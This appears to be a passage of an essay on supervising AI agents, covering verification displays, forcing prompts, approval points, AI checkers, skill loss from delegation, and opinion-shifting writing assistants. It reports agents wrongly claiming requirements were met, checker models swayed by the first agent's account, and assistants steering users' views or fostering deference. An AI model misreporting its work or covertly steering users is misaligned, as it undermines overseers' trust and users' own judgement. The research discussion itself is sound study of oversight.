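Most attempts in the programming study failed at the step of choosing evidence. A list of the agent's assumptions should help with this step, because each assumption is something to check. If the night-shift agents had listed "each report describes a different incident", the researcher would have known to look for repeats.

Participants in the browsing studies liked seeing lists of the agent's assumptions, and two participants in the second study used them to find errors. In the third study, however, people didn't detect more errors with the display that included these lists. Letting people change the assumptions may work better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users were better at verifying and steering a data analysis when they could edit its subgoals and assumptions.

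An agent can only list the assumptions it has identified, and it can be wrong about whether it met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately designed their display to follow the agent's account, so it showed a green check mark next to any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met. They suspect that these marks contributed to people's false confidence. Testing the same list without the check marks would be worthwhile.

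Source links have a similar problem. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A link helps if it leads straight to the relevant fact. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. A link to the aquarium's price list easily meets that condition, but a link to a hundred-page report may not.

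Even with a perfect link, readers can only confirm that the agent's source contains the figure. They won't find out if a better source gives a different one. One participant complained about this.

### Prompts to think first

Another remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept a result, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants followed wrong AI suggestions less often than people who received simple explanations, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three such functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

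*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on longer work. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

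Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those in the "what if" group accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked. After Ghosh and colleagues accounted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate review were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). They recommend the assumptions prompt in their abstract, but these results give little reason to expect it to work better than no prompt.

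This experiment may have been less encouraging than the one from 2021 because participants had already read and rated the draft when the prompt appeared, and so had a first impression to defend. A general prompt to think also gives people no guidance on where to look. Nearly everyone in the programming study made some additional check, so a more useful prompt might be "What input would make this program give a wrong answer?", though none of these studies tested that question.

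### Saving attention for steps that can't be undone

A person who can't check everything could concentrate on the steps that are hard to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend placing checks before such steps, and also where uncertainty is high or other people will bear the consequences. A wrong estimate of the aquarium's prices does no harm until someone buys the passes, so the agent should stop and ask for confirmation before the purchase.

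The main argument for requesting approval less often is that frequent requests wear people out. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Someone with an hour can give 120 requests half a minute each, or six requests ten minutes each. In half a minute, they would probably miss the refund mistake.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and recorded what each described clearly. Forty clearly described how the agent uses tools, but only six clearly described where a person or rule could stop it, and only two how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls that they don't describe publicly, and the study didn't test whether well-placed checks catch more errors.

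This remedy suits purchases, deletions and messages better than research. Nothing irreversible happens when an agent decides to count repeated reports as separate incidents. The irreversible step comes months later, when the hospital changes its shifts, and by then that decision is hard to find among all the work that depends on it. The researcher would need one check when the agents settle their definitions and another before anyone acts on the conclusion.

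### A second AI system as checker

Users already ask AI systems to check each other. One of the developers gave the same task to two agents and had more confidence when their reports were similar. That confidence is justified only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and language models make many of the same ones. Asking an agent to check its own work is even less reliable, because whatever led it to ignore refunds may lead it to overlook them again.

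A checker can also be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* applies automation bias to language models that look for security weaknesses in code, and examines whether they rely too much on assurances from other software. A checking system that reads the first agent's explanation before looking at the work could be swayed by it, as a person can be when the process seems reasonable. It seems safer to give the system the original request and the raw material without the first agent's account. Few public descriptions show whether a checker is independent in this way. Shi and DiFranzo found that only four of their 63 sources made this clear.

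A second system would probably be most useful if it produced evidence instead of a verdict. For the club's accounts, it could run a charge of £40 and a refund of £40, and show the user that the program still requests £40. The user would then only have to read the result and act on it. Participants in the programming study were fairly good at those two steps. In the 35 cases where they had revealing evidence, they recognised the defect 30 times and fixed it 26 times (74%), whereas they fixed 39% of all silent defects. But they had mostly designed those tests themselves and knew what they were looking for. People who receive a test from a machine may do worse. An experiment could check this by giving half the participants a revealing test they hadn't asked for.

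## What delegation does to skill and judgement

People check an agent's work partly with skills they already have. Advanced programmers, for example, fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did. If delegation weakens such skills, or keeps people from acquiring them, those who delegate most will become worse at checking the agent's work.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke observes that readers treat one AI paper after another as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. Part of the problem is that four effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a trainee pharmacist works out drug doses with an AI assistant. She may get more doses right while using it. She may later get fewer right without it than she did before she started using it. She may never learn the method, so that her own skill stays the same. Or she may stop asking whether a dose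 makes sense, and pass on a misplaced decimal point that she could have spotted.

Each effect needs its own comparison.

| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Doing better with the aid | Give the aid to a random half of a group and compare results while they have it |
| Doing worse when it is removed | Test everyone unaided, give a random half the aid for some time, then test everyone unaided again |
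| Failing to learn | Let random halves of a group of beginners practise with and without the aid, then give both the same unaided test |
| No longer judging answers | Make the aid wrong on random questions, and compare the errors people accept with those they make unaided |

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found that programmers wrote a web server 55.8% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. That is good evidence of the first effect, but it doesn't show what they could do without Copilot afterwards. Emma Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants with no technical background, who could then do data science tasks that they couldn't do without it. The consultants lost these new abilities when they no longer had the AI, so Wiles and colleagues compared it to an exoskeleton. The consultants hadn't learned to do the tasks themselves,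 but they hadn't necessarily lost any skill they had before.

### What people learn while AI helps them

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. In maths practice sessions, some pupils used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to make it give hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor.

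The pupils then took an exam without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but pupils who had a huge advantage in practice with it had no similar advantage in the exam. Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to what pupils had learned. Pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

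The 17% gap shows that pupils who practised with AI learned less than the others. It doesn't show that they lost skill, although people often describe it as what happens when AI is taken away. The trial compared pupils with other pupils, not with their own earlier scores, so a pupil could do 17% worse than the others and still know more maths than before the lesson. The trial also tested pupils soon after they had practised, so it can't show whether the gap lasted.

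Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning a new part of a skill they already had. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution on request. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for the tasks. They then took a quiz without AI.

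The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 15 percentage points (reported as 17%). The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had more practice at this, encountering a median of three errors during the tasks compared with one in the AI group. The group without AI also felt they had learned more, so in this case people's impressions were roughly right.

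The AI group didn't save much time either, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. They finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. All of them finished the second task, though, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight afterwards. The programmers were paid a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to care about Trio the next day. Someone who needs the library for their job might go back and read the code. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the main trial relied on screen recordings.

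Other studies found gains, or harm only to some people. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had physics students learn one lesson from a specially designed AI tutor and another in a class with group work. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those who had qualified for elite international contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was even associated with better results where AI was banned. The paper attributes this to qualifying rounds filtering out people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better. That is plausible, but the study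 didn't assign users to either habit, and it measured AI use only indirectly.

*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of the material. The analysis covers a much larger group than any trial could, but it can't rule out that other changes over the same years explain the results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out more generally that experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't show what they have learned. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

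### Losing a skill one already had

The pupils and programmers were learning something new, so they had no existing skill to lose. There is much less evidence about people who were already good at a task. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Before their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. After some months with AI, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without it.

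This is close to the right comparison for detecting a lost skill, and the drop is large enough to matter to patients. But no group of doctors continued without AI over the same months, so the rate could have fallen because the patients changed or the doctors became busier.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used a design closer to the ideal, but tested a less important skill. Participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help available on request, then without help again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. But they may already have been worse at puzzles or less interested in them, and the first round can show only part of that difference. The study does show that participants asked for help more often when it cost them less.

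Losing a skill could also lead people to delegate more, and so lose more of it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of science and engineering students, proposes a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students who delegate get less practice, find the work harder, and so delegate more. A single survey can't show a cycle because it doesn't follow anyone over time. Some students might delegate more because they already found the work hard, with no decline in their ability.

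### Accepting an answer without judging it

A person can keep a skill without using it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which the person uses the system to support their own thinking.

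They tested this with puzzles that invite a wrong first answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

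People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people without it (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

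Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that someone followed as surrender, which overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of on their own, so many would have given it anyway. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot made no difference to people who didn't ask it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of the cases where someone asked, much lower than the 79.8% counted as surrender.

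In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people do worse both with and without the chatbot. In the third, which had 450 online participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without these incentives. The table shows how often each group was right.

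| Third experiment | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender, but their table shows no sign that these made a wrong chatbot answer less harmful. Wrong answers lowered people's scores by about 12 points without incentives and about 19 points with them, because motivated people also did much better alone. The difference between 12 and 19 could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

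Shaw and Nave acknowledge that following the chatbot isn't always a failure of judgement. Participants had no warning that it would be wrong half the time, and little reason to expect that of a chatbot they might use every day for harder questions. The experiments don't show whether people who accept a chatbot's answers uncritically for an hour get into the habit of doing so.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers who used it at least weekly. People with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's summary, *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers.

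But a survey can't show that trust came first. People who check often may find mistakes and trust AI less as a result. The workers may also have thought less about some tasks because little depended on them. Microsoft Research, which employs several of the researchers behind the survey, reports that people review AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Nobody checked whether the workers had accepted anything false.

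### Brain recordings of essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and thinking, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people, mostly students, while they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine, and one had no tools. There were three sessions over four months, with 20 minutes for each essay, according to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*.

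Kosmyna and colleagues found that the group who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble recalling what they had written. They called the downside of such reliance "cognitive debt". The weak connections are hard to interpret. A person who adds up figures with a calculator would probably also show less brain activity than one who does it mentally, and nobody would infer damage from that. The trouble with recall is also unsurprising if ChatGPT wrote much of the text.

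The claim about lasting effects depends on an optional fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), only 18 people remained by then. The former ChatGPT users still seemed less engaged, but there were only about nine of them, too few to show much. They had also had less practice at writing essays unaided than the other group, which by itself could explain the difference. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) recommend a more conservative reading. The recordings show that people are less engaged in writing an essay when ChatGPT helps, but not that anyone became worse at writing.

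### Signs of surrender in real conversations

All these experiments set people a task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

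A conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. Beliefs are at risk when Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up. Values are at risk when the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person. Actions are at risk when the user lets Claude decide or act for them in matters that involve their values. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and to say when to send it, and they seemed to send the text unchanged.

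Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, the rate rises to about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but stays under 1% in those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote that "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

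One version of Claude discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The first step kept almost 90% of the moderate and severe cases, so it missed just over a tenth. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" passes unless the human chose "severe".

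Severe cases are so rare that small rating errors could greatly distort the estimate. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors. The study could also miss people who come to regret following Claude's advice but never return to say so.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage people to defer to it, although some may simply want to. The ratings don't measure skill, because the study looked at single conversations and had no record of what people could do before or after. The study's low rate of potential harm in software development doesn't contradict Shen and Tamkin, since programmers can fail to learn a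 library without acquiring false beliefs or acting against their values.

### Whether unaided tests measure the wrong thing

A defender of the extended mind can object to most of the tests of skill. If we took away Otto's notebook and he couldn't say where the museum was, we wouldn't conclude that the notebook had damaged his memory. Likewise, on the extended view, a quiz that bans AI tests only part of the programmer, so we should test the programmer and the assistant together.

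There is some truth in this even if one doesn't accept the extended mind. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people lose the skill of navigating by the stars because they have satellite navigation, since those people can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

The strength of the objection depends partly on how likely the person is to lose the aid. Suppose someone gets 90 of 100 tasks right with AI and 60 without it, while a colleague who has always worked alone gets 70 right. On average, the AI user does better as long as the AI is available for more than a third of the tasks. By that standard, a slight loss of unaided skill is worth accepting. But the average is misleading if the AI is most likely to be missing when the task matters most, for example when a hospital's network fails during an emergency. And if the assistant is part of the person's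 mind, losing it is an injury, which gives them more reason to worry about depending on a company's servers.

The objection doesn't apply to Shaw and Nave's experiments, because they tested people *with* the chatbot. When it was wrong, the person and chatbot together did worse than a person alone. Their results still partly support the defender. If people's habits stayed the same, having the chatbot would improve their average score whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time, and most assistants are right much more often than that about such puzzles. But an average counts all errors equally, and a pharmacist who gets more doses right overall may still let through a fatal one.

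The objection is weakest for supervision. A person who supervises an AI system has to notice what it gets wrong, and can't rely on the same system to do that. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines cognitive debt as output that someone produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct. Those three abilities aren't equally important. A manager who can't write a program but can tell when it's wrong is much better placed than one who can do neither. So Shen and Tamkin's questions about finding errors test an ability that a supervisor needs, even if the AI will always be there to write the code.

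Their quiz is still an imperfect test of supervision, because a supervisor at work could use AI to investigate suspicious code. A fairer test would give people both the assistant and some faulty work, as the experiment with silent defects did, but only after they had spent weeks working with or without AI.

The objection also assumes that the person and the AI form one thinker. But someone who sends a task to an agent and reads the report the next day is working with a separate party. We can reasonably ask what that person understands without the agent, just as we would ask what a manager understands without their clerk.

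### Ways of delegating that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
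| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the people without AI, who averaged 67% according to Anthropic. The other 12 averaged 33%. So half the group apparently learned as much as they would have without AI, and the other half accounted for the whole gap. The people who only asked about concepts made many errors but fixed them on their own, and they finished nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored no better than those who pasted it.

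But the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been the more curious or able ones, who would have done well anyway, and two people are far too few to justify recommending the method in the first row. Bastani and colleagues' trial is better evidence on this point because chance decided which pupils got the version that gave hints. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, also associates harm to critical thinking with general-purpose tools that have no teaching safeguards. In both the maths trial and the programming trial, people who used AI but still had to work something out themselves learned about as much as those without it.

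An agent leaves its user less to work out than a chatbot does. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more for that reason, though they tested only a chatbot. The night-shift researcher could still do some of that work by classifying a hundred reports before looking at the agents' labels, then asking the agents to explain each disagreement. The agents will deliver their ten pages either way, so the researcher would have to choose to do this. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* gives little reason to expect such habits to develop by themselves, since neither senior students nor those with more experience of AI were reliably more careful in using it.

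## How tools and their providers shape a person's conclusions

A tool can steer a researcher's conclusions even if they have lost none of their skill, because people can only judge the information that reaches them. *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the psychologist Giuseppe Riva noticed this while looking for a place to have dinner with a colleague in Los Angeles. Both opened Google Maps, and their phones listed very different restaurants. They could each weigh their options carefully, but they hadn't chosen which restaurants were listed.

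Suppose the night-shift researcher asks an assistant to help write a recommendation to the hospital. The assistant selects five reports to quote, all of them about handovers. It titles the document "How to improve handovers", which treats the cause as settled. It fills in a half-hour overlap between shifts as the default. It also writes the opening paragraph, so the researcher starts by correcting sentences instead of working out their own view. The researcher can reverse all of these choices, but only after noticing that they were choices.

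### System 0

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) with slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a "system 0", a layer of AI that prepares information before either kind of thinking starts. This layer includes all the AI systems that a particular person deals with, rather than a single program or device.

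Riva is one of the researchers behind the System 0 proposal. Its latest version, *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026), predicts that these systems will increasingly anticipate what each user wants, become harder to notice as they improve, and decide what deserves attention before the user has asked a question. The paper contrasts this with Shaw and Nave's account, in which a person consults a chatbot and adopts its answer. It argues that this is ordinary deference, like a patient accepting a confident doctor's diagnosis, whereas System 0 influences the user before there is any answer to defer to.

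Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that people who habitually use satellite navigation get disoriented without it, but they also accept that people can depend on an ordinary tool. They cite a study in which people did not feel that AI-written text was their own, yet declared themselves its authors. That missing sense of ownership counts against the theory, which holds that users experience the AI's output as their own.

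The System 0 proposal is partly a new name for something decades old, since *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) counts search engines as part of System 0. Newspaper editors, too, have always decided what readers see before readers think about it. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper is visibly a newspaper and gives everyone the same pages, while System 0 adapts to each user and learns from the response. This reply doesn't work for search engines, and personal adaptation isn't new either. A secretary who has sorted a manager's letters for twenty years also learns what the manager wants to see, and the manager may forget that anyone is sorting them.

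But a secretary works for one manager, while one company can adjust what millions of people see. The influence is also harder to discover than a newspaper's, because two readers of a newspaper see the same front page and can argue about it. Riva noticed the difference only because his colleague was standing beside him with another phone. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues use the term "cognitive colonization" for what happens when a company's aims enter the way a person thinks. One can share this worry without accepting that the software is part of anyone's mind. Riva fears, for example, that AI companies will take money from advertisers to push users towards a choice without telling them.

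*Position* concludes from the System 0 proposal that conventional oversight cannot reach influence at this level. That seems too pessimistic. People may not be able to detect the influence by introspection, but anyone who can compare what different people saw can measure it, as researchers have done with writing assistants.

### Experiments with biased writing assistants

*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes people writing film reviews with a tool that suggested mostly positive or mostly negative phrases. Those whose opinion of the film already matched the suggestions didn't realise the tool was biased until the researchers told them.

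In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favored one side. The side it favored affected both what they wrote, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

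In March 2026, a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman published two newer experiments with over 2,500 participants in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, either alone or with biased AI suggestions, and then rated their own position from 1 to 5. Those who received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side. That difference is about an eighth of the scale's range, so it could sway someone who is undecided but would rarely convert a firm opponent. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

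The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. This finding is less secure because people chose whether to accept any. But those who rejected them all probably disagreed with the AI more to begin with, which should have made the shift look smaller.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions shifted people's opinions even when researchers told them about the bias before or after they wrote. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments that people only read. One explanation is that people partly persuade themselves of an opinion by writing it down.

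To study what happens during writing, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant and showed each of them a replay of the session. Suggestions appeared when the writer paused for a second or two, often to think. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Some participants argued against a suggestion, and so still wrote about its topic. Participants mostly felt in full control because they could reject or change any sentence.

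Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the writer would mention it by 3.97. If someone had a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness without a suggestion, seeing one would raise it to about 50%. When the analysis counted only words that people typed themselves, the factor was 1.65, which would raise the same 20% to about 29%.

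This association may partly reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, because the assistant continues what is already on the page. Someone who has begun to write about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the groups is better evidence because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with others around the world. The typical writer took a quarter of their words from the assistant but finished only about 10% sooner.

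The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so an ordinary one may have less effect. Participants also rated their opinions after a single short piece of writing, so the ratings can't show whether the shift lasts. However, *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions influence opinions more, and an agent's finished report is far longer than a sentence. A fixed slant was enough to shift opinions without any information about the writer, which supports the comparison with newspapers.

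### Who may edit Otto's notebook

Once Otto buys a paper notebook, its manufacturer has no further control over it. If he switches to an app that stores his notes and answers questions about them, the company that runs it can change how it answers, raise the price, shut down the app, or read what he has written.

The company that runs Otto's app can change its answers without changing his notes. When Otto asks where the exhibition is, the app's answer is that the museum is on 53rd Street. After an update, the answer also mentions a pleasant gallery on 51st Street with no queue, because the gallery has paid for the mention. Otto endorsed the museum entry when he wrote it down, but he never endorsed the rule that determines what else appears beside it. The night-shift researcher has a similar problem if the provider replaces the language model and the new one applies the same stored definition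 differently.

Otto is also a captive customer, because he can't remember what he would lose by leaving. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) describes phone contracts as rent that people pay for access to a part of their own minds that also shows them adverts. The price would be a problem on the scaffolded view too, since the company's power comes from how much Otto needs the app.

Companies have already withdrawn tools that people relied on. Tesink and colleagues describe Patient R, who had a brain implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. She felt it had given her new abilities to act, but after several years the manufacturer ran into financial trouble and made her have it removed. She still suffered from the loss years later. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, report that OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model affected an estimated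 800,000 users. They also report that platforms in China removed companion chatbots in response to rules against engineering emotional dependence. The rules were meant to protect users, but the removals also harmed them by cutting millions of people off from their past conversations.

Still, Otto might want the company to make some changes, such as correcting the address if the museum moves. A reasonable rule would let the company propose a change, but Otto would have to approve it before it takes effect, and the old entry would stay visible. As his memory gets worse, he may no longer be able to judge the proposals. He could then choose someone to approve them for him, perhaps a daughter, but not the company, since it profits from them.

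### Whether interference wrongs the person

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's mental integrity but doesn't define it. Tesink and colleagues start from a case they think should be uncontroversial: someone interferes with a person's mind if they intentionally alter its physical basis to change the person's mental states. On the extended view of the mind, that basis can include a notebook or a phone, so the right would protect those too.

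Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos have argued that the law should widen its definition of personal assault to include intentional harm to devices that are closely enough integrated with someone's thinking. Palermos has also argued that data on such devices could deserve protection under a right to mental privacy.

In practice, the usual and extended views differ in what a victim has to show. On the usual view, removing Patient R's implant wronged her because of the distress that followed, whereas on the extended view the removal itself was an infringement and would have been one even if she had felt fine. The extended view would help Otto, who might not remember what he had lost and so could hardly testify about it. But Tesink and colleagues accept that, on this view, prison could infringe prisoners' mental integrity just by separating them from their phones. Some readers will take this as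 a criticism of prisons, and others will conclude that the argument counts too many things as infringements.

Cognitive liberty is a broader idea, roughly a person's freedom to decide how to use their own mind. If a care home banned Otto's notebook, it would restrict this freedom without altering any entries. The legal scholar Marc Blitz has argued that courts should protect technologies that support externalised thought. Bye and Kuhlmann invoke cognitive liberty against institutions that treat long, personal exchanges with chatbots as a mistake to correct. Cognitive liberty gives people a claim to use the tools they think with, but it offers little guidance on what those tools may do to them.

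A sceptic can reply that ordinary law is enough. Someone who tears out Otto's page damages his property, and a company that sells his notes violates his privacy. Consumer law can limit unfair price rises and sudden closures. The law can take his dependence into account directly, so no court would have to decide where his mind ends. Stealing a wheelchair is worse than stealing a bicycle of the same value because the owner depends on the wheelchair, whether or not it is part of the owner's body.

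This reply is convincing for the torn page and the sold notes, but less so for the gallery that paid for a mention. In that case, the company altered no entry and revealed no secret, and Otto probably agreed to updates when he accepted its terms. The extended view doesn't help much here either, because the writing assistants shifted people's opinions within one short session, far too soon for the assistants to count as part of anyone's mind.

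Some definitions of mental interference might cover such cases without any claim about extended minds. Birks and Buyx, as Tesink and colleagues quote them, count intentionally creating or altering a person's desire as interference when it is done by means other than engaging their autonomous thought. But a suggestion that the death penalty violates the Constitution is an argument, and the writer does think about it. The writer can't assess why this argument appeared and others did not. A duty on companies not to steer users secretly for a third party would address that problem more directly and could be part of ordinary consumer law.

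### Which safeguards would help

Portability, the ability to move one's notes to another provider, would protect Otto if his app raised its price or closed, but it would not preserve the way the app answered. The night-shift researcher could export their notes in a minute, but would have to learn from scratch which questions the new assistant gets wrong.

If the language model runs on a company's servers, the app has to send the company the relevant notes with each question, even when Otto stores them on his own device. If the model also runs on his device, the company can't read his questions, withdraw the model or quietly replace it, as long as the software doesn't send data back or update itself. Stronge favours systems of this kind, though a local model keeps whatever slant it had when Otto installed it.

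A notice about changes is more useful when it is specific. A researcher can't check a notice that says only "We have improved your assistant." The provider could instead put ten of the researcher's earlier questions to the old and new models and show any answers that differ.

Warnings failed in the writing experiments, which is a reason to doubt that disclosing commercial influence alone would protect users. A label showing that a particular gallery paid to appear is more precise than a general warning about bias, so it might work better. Records of who paid for what could also help regulators and journalists, who could compare what a company showed different people. Elizabeth Churchill, a human–computer interaction specialist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, suggests that systems list their sources and warn that they may have missed others.

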